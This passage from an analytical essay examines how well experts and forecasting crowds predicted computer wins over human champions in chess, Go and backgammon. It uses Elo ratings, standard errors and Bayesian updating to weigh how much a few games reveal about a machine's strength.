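The forecast also confused learning during a match with learning between matches. A champion can change his approach overnight during a match, while programmers hesitate to change a system they have no time to test, but the engineers have the advantage between matches. After the 1996 match, the Deep Blue team told Horgan that patching some "potholes" could easily have turned the result around, and it then had over a year to patch them. The experts used Kasparov's recovery in Philadelphia, which was good evidence of what he could learn in a week, to predict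 what would happen fifteen months later.

Even during the match, Kasparov had a smaller advantage than before. He complained of a "very flexible, quickly changing opponent" and noted the team's claim that it could now change the program's style mid-match.

This kind of reversal also happens between humans. In *Deep Blue rediscovered*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler relays a comparison with Mikhail Botvinnik, who lost world championship matches to Smyslov and Mikhail Tal but beat each of them in the return match. On this account, the winners had trouble coping with having already won. A winner also has less reason to change than a loser, who knows what needs fixing.

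The sceptics also used the evidence inconsistently. They dismissed Deep Blue's one win as too little evidence, but treated Kasparov's three wins in the same week as a trend.

### The sceptics' reply

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Schaeffer and Plaat asked whether it was better than the best humans and answered, "No, at least not yet." They admired the machine and praised its second game, but they believed that Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to convert his opportunities. They also pointed out that Deep Blue had not played the other top grandmasters. A human challenger had to qualify by beating them, whereas IBM had paid for its match. They thought Karpov's positional style might have given Deep Blue trouble.

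It is hard to say whether Kasparov or Deep Blue played better once both sides' errors are corrected. Later analysis showed that Kasparov could have drawn game 2 and won game 4, which would have given him the match 3½–2½. But Deep Blue had missed a draw in game 1, and correcting that as well makes the score 3–3. Kasparov could have drawn game 2 only because Deep Blue had spoiled a winning position with its final move. With both sides' errors corrected, he still falls short of the four points that most experts had expected.

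Deep Blue also deserves credit for some of the chances Kasparov missed. After his forecast failed, Keene suspected in *Playing the blues* (1997) that Kasparov had lost the match more than Deep Blue had won it. Yet he described how calculation kept the machine in the game when its position was bad, and thought that Kasparov's frustration in games 3, 4 and 5 had contributed to his collapse in game 6. The grandmaster Patrick Wolff had little patience with excuses, telling Weber that this was "real chess" and that Kasparov had shown psychological weakness.

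The lack of other opponents is a better objection, because IBM had spent fifteen months preparing to play one man. Lev Alburt, a former U.S. champion, had said that 100 grandmasters could beat Deep Blue, and he offered to bet $10,000 that it would lose to Boris Gulko, a grandmaster outside the world's top 50. Deep Blue never competed again, so the claim was not tested, but 100 was probably far too many. Before the rematch, Newborn had estimated that perhaps only ten players in the world could win one game and draw two in six against Kasparov, as the weaker machine of 1996 had done. For Alburt to be right, Kasparov would have had to be unusually bad at playing computers, but he had won four games against Deep Blue over the two matches.

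Schaeffer and Plaat's claim was more modest and is harder to dismiss. Observers drew very different conclusions from the same six games. Chabris called Deep Blue "one of the greatest chess players of all time", and Levy put it in the top four. Without games against Karpov or Anand, nobody could show which was right.

### The two views after fifteen months

Those who thought in February 1996 that full victory was near were right that a machine would soon win a match. McDermott conceded that he and many others had been wrong. But Krauthammer had predicted that Kasparov would eventually lose 6–0. The rematch was level until the last game, so it did not show how soon such a score would come.

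Krauthammer had also expected raw computing power to decide the matter, but it only partly explains Deep Blue's better result in 1997. Deep Blue's score in 1996 corresponds to a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's, and its score in 1997 to one about 60 points above, a gain of about 180 points, although six-game matches are too short to measure this well. Doubling the computer's speed accounts for 60 to 80 of those points. The rest came from better chess knowledge, Kasparov's poor choices and luck, and nobody can now work out how much each contributed.

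Krauthammer took the rematch as support for his view. In *Be Afraid* (Washington Examiner, 1997), published that month, he dismissed the final score as the result of an opening slip and argued that game 2 was what mattered, because the machine had won a position with almost no tactics. He thought enough calculation had turned into something like intuition. The long search before the bishop move fits that idea, but Benjamin and the other grandmasters had spent months improving how the machine judged such positions, so game 2 cannot show what speed alone would have achieved.

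The sceptics predicted the wrong score and the wrong winner for the rematch. They were right that machines did not yet dominate, and that the win of 10 February 1996 was a poor guide to the next match. But they expected this because they thought Kasparov would adapt, when the actual reason was that IBM rebuilt the machine. The rebuild made Kasparov's five good games in Philadelphia an equally poor guide.

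People could doubt that the first win meant much without believing that humans would stay ahead. Seirawan had expected Kasparov to win the rematch quite easily and blamed the loss on Kasparov's preparation. Yet he wrote in his article with colleagues that the defeat was inevitable, whether it came in 1997 or 2007.

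## The view that it depends on why the machine won

Seirawan called the champion's defeat inevitable but allowed ten years for it. Predicting the date more precisely takes more than the score of one game or match. People who hold the third view ask where the machine's strength comes from, how fast it is improving, and how far it still is behind the best humans. If its builders can keep improving the method, even a win over a lesser champion is a serious warning.

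In 1996 this approach would have pointed to a close rematch, because IBM still had so much to improve. But few outsiders knew enough about Deep Blue to reason this way. They knew much more about AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014. On 27 January 2016 DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui the previous October. It explained how the program worked and announced a match in March against Lee Sedol of South Korea, whom it called the top player of the past decade. Many people recorded forecasts over the next six weeks.

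### How AlphaGo worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis put the average number of possible moves per turn at 200, compared with 20 in chess, according to Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time*. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering 1.6 billion sequences in Go and 160,000 in chess. Programmers also had no simple way to score an unfinished position, since Go has no equivalent of counting pieces in chess.

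Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, explains in the British Go Journal's *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (2016) that faster processors hardly helped Go programs until 2006. Programmers then adopted Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays out thousands of games from the current position, partly at random, counts how often each move leads to a win, and concentrates on the moves that are doing well. With this method, more computing power produced stronger play. In 2008 a program needed a nine-stone handicap to beat a professional, and in 2013 another won with a three-stone handicap.

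By 2014 the best programs had reached top amateur level. That year, and again in October 2015, a program won the first game of a five-game match against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, an amateur who had been German champion eleven times. Both programs then lost their matches.

DeepMind added two neural networks, which learn patterns from examples by adjusting millions of numerical connections. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, describe the process, which had four steps:

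1. The team trained a "policy network" on 30 million moves from games between strong human players. Given a position, it predicts an expert's next move, and it eventually got 57 per cent right. The previous record was 44 per cent.
2. They had versions of this network play thousands of games against each other and adjusted them toward the moves that won, a form of trial and error known as reinforcement learning.
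3. They used games of self-play to train a "value network", which takes any position and estimates who will win.
4. During a game, AlphaGo runs a Monte Carlo tree search with both networks. The policy network limits the search to promising moves, and the value network scores the positions they lead to, so the program need not search every line to the end.

After the second step, the policy network could beat the best existing programs without looking ahead. With search added, AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won all but one of about 500 games against them. The techniques were familiar, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told Scientific American that the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined them.

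### Room for improvement

Deep Blue's evaluation of chess positions improved when Benjamin found a gap in it and an engineer filled it. AlphaGo's evaluation of Go positions came from training, so DeepMind could improve it by training the networks further. Stronger networks also play better games against each other, and those games are better training data for the next round.

The Go programmer Anders Kierulf, in *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, listed improvements the team could make before March. It could train the value network on 100 million positions instead of 30 million, improve the fast playouts, rebalance the two ways of scoring a position, add a library of openings and use more computers. He also thought individual mistakes would be hard to fix. In the second game against Fan, AlphaGo had played a standard move in a position where that move was wrong. IBM could fix a bug in Deep Blue overnight,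 but feeding one corrected position to a network trained on 30 million others would change almost nothing.

Miles Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, gave the fullest statement of the third view before the match. He argued that judging what the win over Fan meant for the underlying methods required first adjusting for hardware, data and effort. DeepMind's published ratings for AlphaGo, at two seconds a move, ranged from about 2200 on the smallest set-up to well over 3000 on the largest, which had 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. More hardware alone could therefore take the same program from amateur to professional level.

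Brundage extended this trend to five minutes a move and got a rating of about 3500, roughly Lee's level. He admitted that the projection was naive. Five minutes was also generous, since Lee and AlphaGo would have two hours each, or little more than a minute a move in a 200-move game. The gains also seemed to be leveling off. A Go forum user noted that increasing the hardware by more than half had raised AlphaGo's rating only from 3140 to 3168.

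Besides hardware, Brundage considered the team's other work on AlphaGo. Hassabis had said at a conference that the team was improving AlphaGo in every way, and the team had hired Fan to help. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of beating Lee.

### The gap in October

Fan played AlphaGo at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. The referee, Toby Manning, reported on the games in the British Go Journal. Each morning they played a formal game with an hour per player, followed by countdown periods of 30 seconds a move. Each afternoon they played an informal game using only the countdown periods. AlphaGo won the formal games 5–0 and the informal ones 3–2. No program had previously beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap.

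Fan was a much weaker player than Lee. He held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks, while Lee held the highest. *Human vs Machine*, by the computer Go researchers Cauwet and Teytaud, placed Fan between 600th and 700th in the world. Fan also made serious mistakes. In the third formal game, AlphaGo gave away a large corner for too little in return, and Fan had a good position until he overreached.

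AlphaGo's own errors were harder to interpret. Diamond noticed that it played conservatively when it was well ahead, as strong players do when the margin of victory doesn't matter. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the games, could tell it was stronger than Fan but not by how much. She doubted it was ready for the world's top players, but thought it might play better against a stronger opponent.

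Ratings give a rough idea of how far AlphaGo was behind Lee in October. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan, which by the Elo formula corresponds to a lead of about 240 points. In the forum thread *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, started by Uberdude (2016), one user pointed out that DeepMind's tests suggested a lead of about 250. Another noted that a rating site gave Fan a 3 per cent chance in a single game against Lee, which implies a gap of about 600 points. AlphaGo was then some 350 points behind Lee, and would win about one game in nine and about one five-game match in eighty.

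These figures combine different rating lists, and the site had only eleven of Fan's games. But Go professionals who studied the moves reached a similar estimate, giving AlphaGo a 5 to 10 per cent chance of winning each game, according to the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. Cauwet and Teytaud report that DeepMind's engineers agreed the October version would have lost to Lee, but said the current one was much stronger.

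So there was little dispute about October. The forecasts depended on whether AlphaGo could gain about 350 points in five months.

AlphaGo's earlier progress suggested that it might improve enough to beat Lee Sedol. Based on a talk in February 2015, forum users believed that AlphaGo was then playing at about the level of a 3-dan amateur, and Uberdude guessed that it had reached 8 dan on the European scale by October. A participant in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* projected for fun that AlphaGo would beat Lee 5–0 if it kept improving at the same rate, and might win 3–2 even if it levelled off. Others objected that AlphaGo might have run on much larger machines in October, so nobody knew how much it would have improved on equal hardware.

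### Forecasts for the match with Lee

Most experts who named a winner soon after the announcement chose Lee Sedol. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected several opinions, including those of Schaeffer and Hajin Lee, then secretary general of the International Go Federation. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui* included the opinion of Jaeho Yang of the Korean Baduk Association. Youkyung Lee's *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game* (2016) reported Lee Sedol's own prediction, which he made at a press conference.

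Two forecasting websites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, combined the estimates of many volunteers. Good Judgment Open's *Will Google's AlphaGo beat world champion Lee Sedol* (2016) attracted 571 forecasters.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Jonathan Schaeffer | Lee to win in March, but a machine victory possible "within a year or two" |
| David Fotland, Go programmer | Lee to win, but to be shocked by the program's strength |
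| Jaeho Yang | Lee to win the match, AlphaGo perhaps one or two games |
| Anders Kierulf | Lee to win the match but lose a game or two |
| Lee Sedol, 22 February | 5–0 or 4–1 to Lee |
| Go forum poll | 23 of 113 votes for AlphaGo |
| A superforecaster on Good Judgment Open | 5% for AlphaGo |
| Hajin Lee | 50% for each side |
| Metaculus, all forecasters | About 64% for AlphaGo |
| Good Judgment Open, all forecasters, 8 March | About 65% for AlphaGo |

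Good Judgment Open now displays a final forecast of 98 per cent, but the question stayed open until AlphaGo had won two games. The forum poll also seems to include late votes. It shows twelve votes for a 4–1 AlphaGo win, but Uberdude congratulated seven people on that prediction when the match ended. Without the extra five votes, AlphaGo's share falls from a fifth to a sixth.

The poll shows that most people on the forum considered Lee the favourite, but not how confident they were. If every voter had given AlphaGo a 40 per cent chance, Lee would have received every vote, so the share of votes is not a probability either.

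### The arguments on each side

People who backed Lee relied mainly on the October games. Schaeffer compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy who had learned very quickly but lacked experience, and experience had mattered a lot in chess and checkers.

The superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments), who posted as Jean-Pierre, used similar evidence. In comments on Good Judgment Open, he cited an analysis by Myungwan Kim, a professional of the highest rank. Kim found that AlphaGo mistimed moves and misjudged how the value of stones changes during a game. He also believed that it needed games against top professionals and would stop improving if it played mostly against itself. Like Brundage, Jean-Pierre considered where the machine's strength came from, but he concluded that this source would soon yield no further improvement.

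Those who favoured AlphaGo expected it to improve a great deal through training that outsiders could not see. One forum user argued that AlphaGo would get stronger by March, but Lee would not. DeepMind could study many of Lee's games, while Lee had only AlphaGo's October games. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, the computer scientist Bart Selman told Conn (2016) that the new learning-based approach put superhuman play "within reach". His colleague Stuart Russell was more cautious. He considered Lee much stronger than Fan, but he could not confidently predict that humans would stay ahead much longer because, he said, Fan had not won a game. Fan had in fact won two games in the informal series.

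#### A timetable from chess

Jean-Pierre also used a delay from chess, counting nine years from a computer's first win over an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to a win over Kasparov. Nine years better fits the delay after a win over a grandmaster, since Deep Thought beat Larsen in 1988 and Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their 1997 match. Schaeffer counted eight years from 1989, when in his account Deep Blue began beating grandmasters regularly. A delay of eight or nine years would have put AlphaGo's win over a player like Lee in 2023 or 2024.

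One case is a weak basis for a timetable, and this one had a particular cause. Deep Blue's builders spent those years making their machine more than a hundred times faster, which required designing new chips. DeepMind, by contrast, could retrain its networks and run them on Google's existing computers. Schaeffer allowed for such differences when he shortened eight years to "a year or two". Jean-Pierre made a smaller allowance, raising an initial estimate of about 1 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent.

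#### The date as evidence

Another user challenged Jean-Pierre with an argument that needed no knowledge of Go. The user asked why DeepMind, if it thought it would probably lose in March, had not scheduled the match for April or May, and why it had offered a million-dollar prize. The user accepted 5 per cent as a fair estimate from the October games but asked what could justify staying below 25 per cent once the date was known. Jean-Pierre replied that people should not read too much into DeepMind's actions.

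Raising a probability from 5 to 25 per cent means moving from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 1 to 3. To justify that, a team with a winning program would have to be about six times as likely to choose that date and prize as a team with a losing one. To justify a rise from 5 to 65 per cent on this evidence alone, it would have to be 35 times as likely.

Six is plausible, but 35 is not. DeepMind knew how its current program fared against the October version, and David Silver, who led the research, said the team had "a lot of reputation" at stake. But Google could easily afford the prize, and even a narrow loss would have brought publicity. IBM had also entered the 1996 match with a barely tested machine, and lost.

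Chris Maddison, a member of the AlphaGo team, told the University of Toronto that DeepMind's private tests gave the team confidence. But the team's only measurement against a professional was from October, and a program that easily beats its predecessor may still have weaknesses that only a strong human would find. Cauwet and Teytaud pointed out that nobody outside DeepMind could test the new version, but thought that DeepMind's optimism could prove justified.

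Lee became less confident after learning how the program worked. In February he thought that AlphaGo was slightly weaker than he was and had not had enough time to catch up, although he said the result would be hard to guess in a year or two. The day before the match, he told reporters that the algorithm had since been explained to him and that it might have acquired some human intuition, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*. He still expected to win, but probably not 5–0.

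### Four games to one

AlphaGo and Lee played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016, with no handicap. Each player had two hours, followed by three countdown periods of 60 seconds. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports on each game. AlphaGo won the first after complicated fighting in which Lee tried to unsettle it. Lee played more safely in the second game and lost again. He returned to his usual style in the third, but AlphaGo won that too, which decided the match.

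Lee won the fourth game. AlphaGo was doing well until Lee played a brilliant 78th move and it responded with a mistake. Maddison said the program had estimated the chance of anyone playing Lee's move at one in ten thousand. A Korean commentator thought Lee could now read AlphaGo better and expected a much closer fifth game. It was close, but AlphaGo won after 280 moves.

Only Lee could adapt during the match. Hassabis had explained beforehand that AlphaGo would not learn between games because it needed several thousand games to improve. The sceptics of 1996 had expected a champion to benefit from this advantage, and Lee may have done so in the fourth game, but too late to affect the outcome.

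A 4–1 result is again a score of 0.8, or a lead of about 240 rating points. If AlphaGo had been 350 points behind in October, it had gained nearly 600 in five months. Five games cannot establish such a figure, but AlphaGo had clearly improved more than most people thought likely. Maddison said that nobody had expected so much. DeepMind had underestimated its program once already, since Hassabis had said in January that it was stronger against Fan than "perhaps we were expecting", according to Le Roux (2016), in *Game over?*

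Some people who asked why the machine had won still made the wrong forecast. Brundage, Kierulf and Jean-Pierre all examined AlphaGo's method, and two of them backed Lee. Kierulf even predicted that the program would be "a different beast" by March. The three differed in how much they expected from training they could not observe. The method was a good reason to expect rapid improvement, but they could not tell from it whether the program would gain 200 points or 600. Schaeffer said a machine would probably lose in March but could win within a year or two. He was wrong about March, but his answer was a reasonable way to express that uncertainty.

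### When Lee was the underdog

After AlphaGo's first two wins, some forecasters made the opposite error and underestimated Lee Sedol, who went on to win game four. Metaculus' *Will Lee Sedol defeat AlphaGo in any of the three games remaining?* drew 73 forecasters, who together put the chance at 25 per cent, or about 9 per cent per game. Go professionals had given AlphaGo a similar chance before the match.

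To judge whether 25 per cent was unreasonable, suppose a forecaster started with no idea how often AlphaGo would beat Lee and treated every winning rate p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance that AlphaGo wins the first two games is then the average of p², or 1/3, and the chance that it wins all five is the average of p⁵, or 1/6. Once it has won two, the chance that it also wins the other three is (1/6)/(1/3), or one half, so Lee would have had a 50 per cent chance of winning at least one of them. After a third loss, his chance of winning at least one of the last two would have been 33 per cent by the same calculation.

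By this standard, the forecasters gave up on Lee too quickly. But they had seen how AlphaGo won, and the commentators had admired its play, so they had some reason to put Lee's chances below 50 per cent.

Lee's win does little to settle whether they were right, because it was only twice as likely on a forecast of 50 per cent as on one of 25 per cent. Finding out whether a group of forecasters is overconfident requires collecting many of its 25 per cent forecasts and checking whether about a quarter of them come true.

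On Metaculus' baseline scale, where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0, the combined forecast on this question scored −109. It still did better than the typical participant, scoring +27 relative to the others. Individual forecasts varied widely, with the middle range running from 10 to 59 per cent, so averaging them reduced the error.

Jean-Pierre's 5 per cent is a more serious miss. Good Judgment Open's combined forecast gave AlphaGo's match win thirteen times the probability that Jean-Pierre did. But this is only one question, and Jean-Pierre had warned other users not to follow the forecast because the forecaster's recent scores had been "awful".

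### Whether AlphaGo surprised forecasters

In 2021, people disagreed about what the forecasts had been. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who argues that AI abilities can jump suddenly, used AlphaGo as an example in a debate that year. He recalled that superforecasters had given it a 20 per cent chance of beating Lee, that he had agreed with them, and that they had been badly wrong.

A reader looked up the records and found that Good Judgment Open had stood at 65 per cent on the eve of the match and Metaculus at 64, and that neither had moved much since early February. If Yudkowsky meant those forecasts, the reader argued, the crowd had been right and he had been wrong, so the episode was a reason to trust forecasters more. Yudkowsky answered that anyone could take part on either site, and that he remembered superforecasters in particular saying about 20 per cent. He cited a comment on Good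 Judgment Open as an example.

Jean-Pierre's comments show that at least one superforecaster was even more doubtful than that, but not what superforecasters thought as a group. Over 80 per cent of the Metaculus forecasters had put AlphaGo's chance above 20 per cent. The two crowds moderately favoured AlphaGo, while many Go players and some individual forecasters expected Lee to win.

The larger surprise had come in January, when DeepMind announced the result of the games with Fan. Metaculus' question *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (2015) had opened for forecasts in December 2015, while the games were still secret. The estimate rose from 30 to 90 per cent after the announcement, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). It stayed below 100 because people disagreed about whether the games were official enough to count.

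That jump supports part of Yudkowsky's point, but the question covered only 2016. Someone who expected a machine to beat a professional within three years could sensibly have put the chance of it happening in 2016 at 30 per cent. So the jump shows that the date surprised people, but it doesn't show that they had thought the event was far off.

Manning said that Go players expected to wait about another ten years, and Diamond had expected five to ten. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom extrapolated the progress of Go programs and estimated about a decade. But Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of experts, and thought that claims of a long wait were arguably based on selective and unscientific polls. Michael Bowling, who had built a nearly perfect program for one form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go would take five years at most. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita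 extended the trend of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in four years, which was one year too early.

People also disagree about how much of the jump came from the method. In a conversation he published with Cotra and Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that Yudkowsky was overestimating the method's share, since hardly anybody had invested in Go before. Brundage had made much the same point in 2016. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was rated only slightly above the best earlier programs.

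But money does not explain everything. The policy network beat those programs without any search, which extra hardware had never enabled them to do. Other programmers were making quick gains with neural networks too. Facebook's program had risen two or three amateur ranks within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen, the leading Japanese program, briefly reached 7 dan on an internet server in January 2016.

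Both explanations would have helped a forecaster before the announcement. By November 2015 the press had reported that Google and Facebook were developing Go programs. Forecasters who extended the old trend were assuming that progress would continue at the pace set by small teams with modest computers, but two of the world's richest companies had just started working on Go.

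## How much a few games can show

Even a forecaster who understands how a machine works has to judge how strong it is, and after a first win there are usually only a few games to judge from. Chance can easily decide so few games. In backgammon, the role of chance is visible because the players roll dice.

### The backgammon match of 1979

BKG 9.8, a backgammon program by Hans Berliner of Carnegie-Mellon University, beat Luigi Villa 7–1 in Monte Carlo on 15 July 1979. Villa had won the world championship a day earlier. The match was an exhibition to seven points, and each side put up $2,500 for the winner. The program ran on a computer in Pittsburgh and played through a robot in Monte Carlo. The tournament director had an assistant roll the robot's dice so that spectators would trust them.

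Villa had little reason to expect a serious opponent, because the backgammon machines then on sale were weak and players assumed this one would be too. Bookmakers took the program more seriously, offering 3 to 2 on it and 1 to 2 on Villa, as Berliner (1980) reports in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion*. Those odds give the program a chance of a little under 40 per cent once the bookmakers' margin is removed. Paul Magriel, a former world champion who had helped with the program, put its chance at 35 to 40 per cent, which Berliner thought too optimistic.

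A backgammon match can end quickly because of doubling. Before rolling, a player may offer to double the stake, and an opponent who refuses loses the game at the current stake. The match between BKG and Villa lasted only five games, which *Computer Backgammon* (Berliner, 1980) describes one by one.

| Game | What happened | Score, BKG–Villa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | BKG doubled early and kept its advantage | 2–0 |
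| 2 | BKG doubled and Villa refused, wrongly in the experts' view | 3–0 |
| 3 | BKG wrongly accepted a double, then hit an exposed piece and won | 5–0 |
| 4 | BKG refused a double | 5–1 |
| 5 | BKG accepted a double, fell behind and won the race home | 7–1 |

The last game shows how much the dice helped. Over 12 turns each, the program rolled 31 more pips (the unit of movement) than Villa. A single roll has a standard deviation of 4.3 pips, so the standard deviation of the difference over 24 rolls is 4.3 × √24, or 21 pips. A lead of 31 or more should therefore come up about one time in 14. Even with this luck, the program had only about a 20 per cent chance of winning. It then rolled a double six and took off its last four pieces. Berliner conceded that it had been lucky to win games 3 and 5, which supplied four of its seven points.

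Several weeks later, Berliner went through the moves. The program had a choice in 73 positions and failed to make the best play in eight of them, though only one of these mistakes caused it any trouble. Villa had made the technically correct play almost every time. Berliner also gave the program the 80 positions where Villa had a choice, and it chose the same play in 51. In the other 29, its choice was clearly better once and clearly worse seven times. Berliner did not feel he was a strong enough player to judge the remaining 21.

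Berliner concluded that Villa was "certainly the better player". He thought a good intermediate player would have about one chance in three of winning a seven-point match against a world-class opponent, and a much smaller chance in a 25-point match. In October he told a Pittsburgh newspaper that he was still slightly better than the program. To beat a champion like that, he said in *Computer Beats Backgammon Champ* (Bishop, 1979), you have "to have luck on your side".

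Other experts were also unimpressed by the score. The backgammon writer Barclay Cooke disputed one of the plays in game 5 that Berliner had praised, and did not accept that the program's win justified it. Cooke (1980) complained in *The Computers* that in backgammon, more than in any other game, the wrong play often turns out to be the winner. Two years later, in *Programming Computers to Play Backgammon*, Woolsey and Goulding (1982) called BKG the best program around, but identified two of its moves against Villa that a good human would have avoided and told the top players that they need not worry yet.

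### When backgammon programs caught up

Berliner planned to add more knowledge to BKG and expected that the best players would then find it hard to beat. The program that did catch up with them, TD-Gammon by IBM's Gerald Tesauro, learned by playing against itself. It is a neural network that estimates each side's chances in a position, and it started with random play. After every move, the training procedure adjusted the network to bring its previous estimate closer to its new one, and at the end of the game it used the actual result. The outcome thus gradually corrected the estimates for earlier positions. With no built-in knowledge of good play, the network reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. Tesauro then added some hand-designed features, and TD-Gammon played better than every earlier program.

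The table shows how TD-Gammon did against leading players. The first three results come from *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995). The last is from an exhibition match at an artificial intelligence conference.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, late 1991 | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
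| 2.0, 1992 | Several top players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1, by early 1995 | Bill Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |
| 3.0, 1998 | Malcolm Davis, then world champion | 100 | −8 | −0.08 |

Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that BKG would have lost 0.3 to 0.4 points a game against such players. By that estimate, it was weaker than even the first version of TD-Gammon. Yet BKG won its only match against a champion, while TD-Gammon lost all four of these series, so judging only by who won would have ranked the weaker program higher.

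Experts trusted TD-Gammon because they could check its moves. In a rollout, a computer plays out the game thousands of times after each possible move, with different dice, and compares the average results. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had opened with the same bold play after certain rolls. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured a different play, a few top players tried it with success, and the old play almost disappeared from tournaments. Kit Woolsey, who in 1982 had told the top players not to worry, analysed dozens of TD-Gammon's games and decided that its judgement of positions was far better than his own.

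Robertie thought that by early 1995, more than fifteen years after the win over Villa, TD-Gammon was within a few hundredths of a point of the best humans and would be the favourite in a long session because it never tired. Davis and Tesauro both analysed the 1998 match and reached similar conclusions, that TD-Gammon may have played better than any human could, apart from one terrible doubling decision that probably lost it the match. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) rates TD-Gammon above the best human players and reports that at least two other neural-network programs also appeared to be superhuman.

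Even hundreds of games may not show which of two strong programs is better. *Which Backgammon Program Is Strongest?* describes how Michael Depreli had pairs of programs play 500 games, but ranked them by rolling out the positions in which they disagreed. The programs were so close in strength that luck would have decided the score.

### Why a first win can come early

A weaker player needs only one good day to record a first win, and every extra game is another opportunity. If a machine wins each game with probability p, its chance of winning at least one of n games is

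1 − (1 − p)^n

A machine that wins 10 per cent of its games has a 47 per cent chance of at least one win in six games. One that wins 5 per cent has a 26 per cent chance in six games and 64 per cent in twenty. The date of a first win therefore depends partly on how often the champion agrees to play.

Fritz won four of about 35 blitz games against Kasparov in 1992. A program with a 10 per cent chance of winning each game would win at least once in 97 per cent of such sessions, so Fritz's first win was little evidence of its strength.

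Kasparov gave machines far fewer opportunities to beat him at slower speeds. In 1990 Deep Thought's builders rated it about 350 points below him, which means an expected score of 0.12 a game. If that score came from 5 wins and 14 draws in every hundred games, Deep Thought had about a 10 per cent chance of winning at least one of the two games it played against him in October 1989. In a twenty-game match it would have had a 64 per cent chance, and the first machine win over a reigning champion in a serious game might have come six years earlier.

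In backgammon, luck makes first wins come even earlier. If an intermediate player has one chance in three of winning a seven-point match against a champion, a program of that strength would win at least one of three such matches 70 per cent of the time.

### The margin of error in six games

Chess has no dice, but players' results still vary from day to day. Deep Blue scored 1, 0, ½, ½, 0 and 0 in its six games against Kasparov in 1996. By the Elo formula, its average of 0.33 puts it about 120 points below him.

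The standard error indicates how far such an average is likely to be from the one that an endless series of similar games would produce. It is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of games:

0.37 / √6 = 0.15

Statisticians usually allow two standard errors on either side of an estimate. That gives a range from 0.03 to 0.64, or from about 600 rating points below Kasparov to about 100 above. Deep Blue could therefore have been far weaker than Kasparov, with an expected score of one point in 33 games, or slightly stronger than him and scored less than expected in this match.

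In the 1997 rematch, Deep Blue scored 0, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 1. The average of 0.58 implies a lead of about 60 rating points, and the standard error is 0.14. The range is now 0.30 to 0.86, or from about 150 points below Kasparov to about 320 above. So the rematch made it very unlikely that Deep Blue was far weaker than Kasparov, but did not establish which of them was stronger.

The scores also don't prove that the machine improved. Its average score rose by 0.25 between the two matches, but the standard error of that difference is 0.21, and chance often produces a rise of that size. IBM's changes to the machine are better evidence that it improved. All these ranges are rough because the method works best with many more than six games.

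A match long enough to settle which player was stronger would have been impractical. If half the games are draws, a 40-point rating lead, like the one Kasparov had in Newborn's figures before the rematch, exceeds two standard errors only after about 150 games, and the longest world championship match lasted 48.

### Weighing each game as evidence

A forecaster rarely needs to know a machine's exact rating. It may be enough to decide between two possibilities, and Bayes' rule is one way to do this. For each game result, the forecaster divides its probability under the first possibility by its probability under the second, then multiplies the odds of the first by that ratio.

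Suppose that Deep Blue in 1996 was either Kasparov's equal or much weaker. It is reasonable to assume that an equal machine wins 30 per cent of its games, draws 40 and loses 30, and that a much weaker one, rated about 270 points lower, wins 5 per cent, draws 25 and loses 70. A win then multiplies the odds that the machine is Kasparov's equal by 30/5, or 6, a draw by 40/25, or 1.6, and a loss by 30/70, or 0.43.

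| Game in 1996 | Deep Blue's result | Multiplier | Odds for "equal" so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Win | 6 | 6 to 1 |
| 2 | Loss | 0.43 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 3 | Draw | 1.6 | 4.1 to 1 |
| 4 | Draw | 1.6 | 6.6 to 1 |
| 5 | Loss | 0.43 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 6 | Loss | 0.43 | 1.2 to 1 |

The first win was strong evidence, and the evidence was slightly stronger after four games. Krauthammer stressed that the match was level at that point, which was the most favourable moment for his case. By the end of the match, the full record barely favoured either possibility.

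An observer has to combine these odds with what they believed beforehand. Someone who gave Deep Blue one chance in ten of being Kasparov's equal should have raised that to 40 per cent after the first game and brought it back down to 12 per cent by the end of the sixth.

A third possibility is that the machine is moderately weaker than the champion, winning perhaps 15 per cent of its games, drawing 35 per cent and losing 50 per cent. The 1996 record favours this over equality by 1.8 to 1, and over great inferiority by 2.1 to 1. A first win is much more useful for ruling out a hopelessly weak machine than for distinguishing a fairly strong one from an equal.

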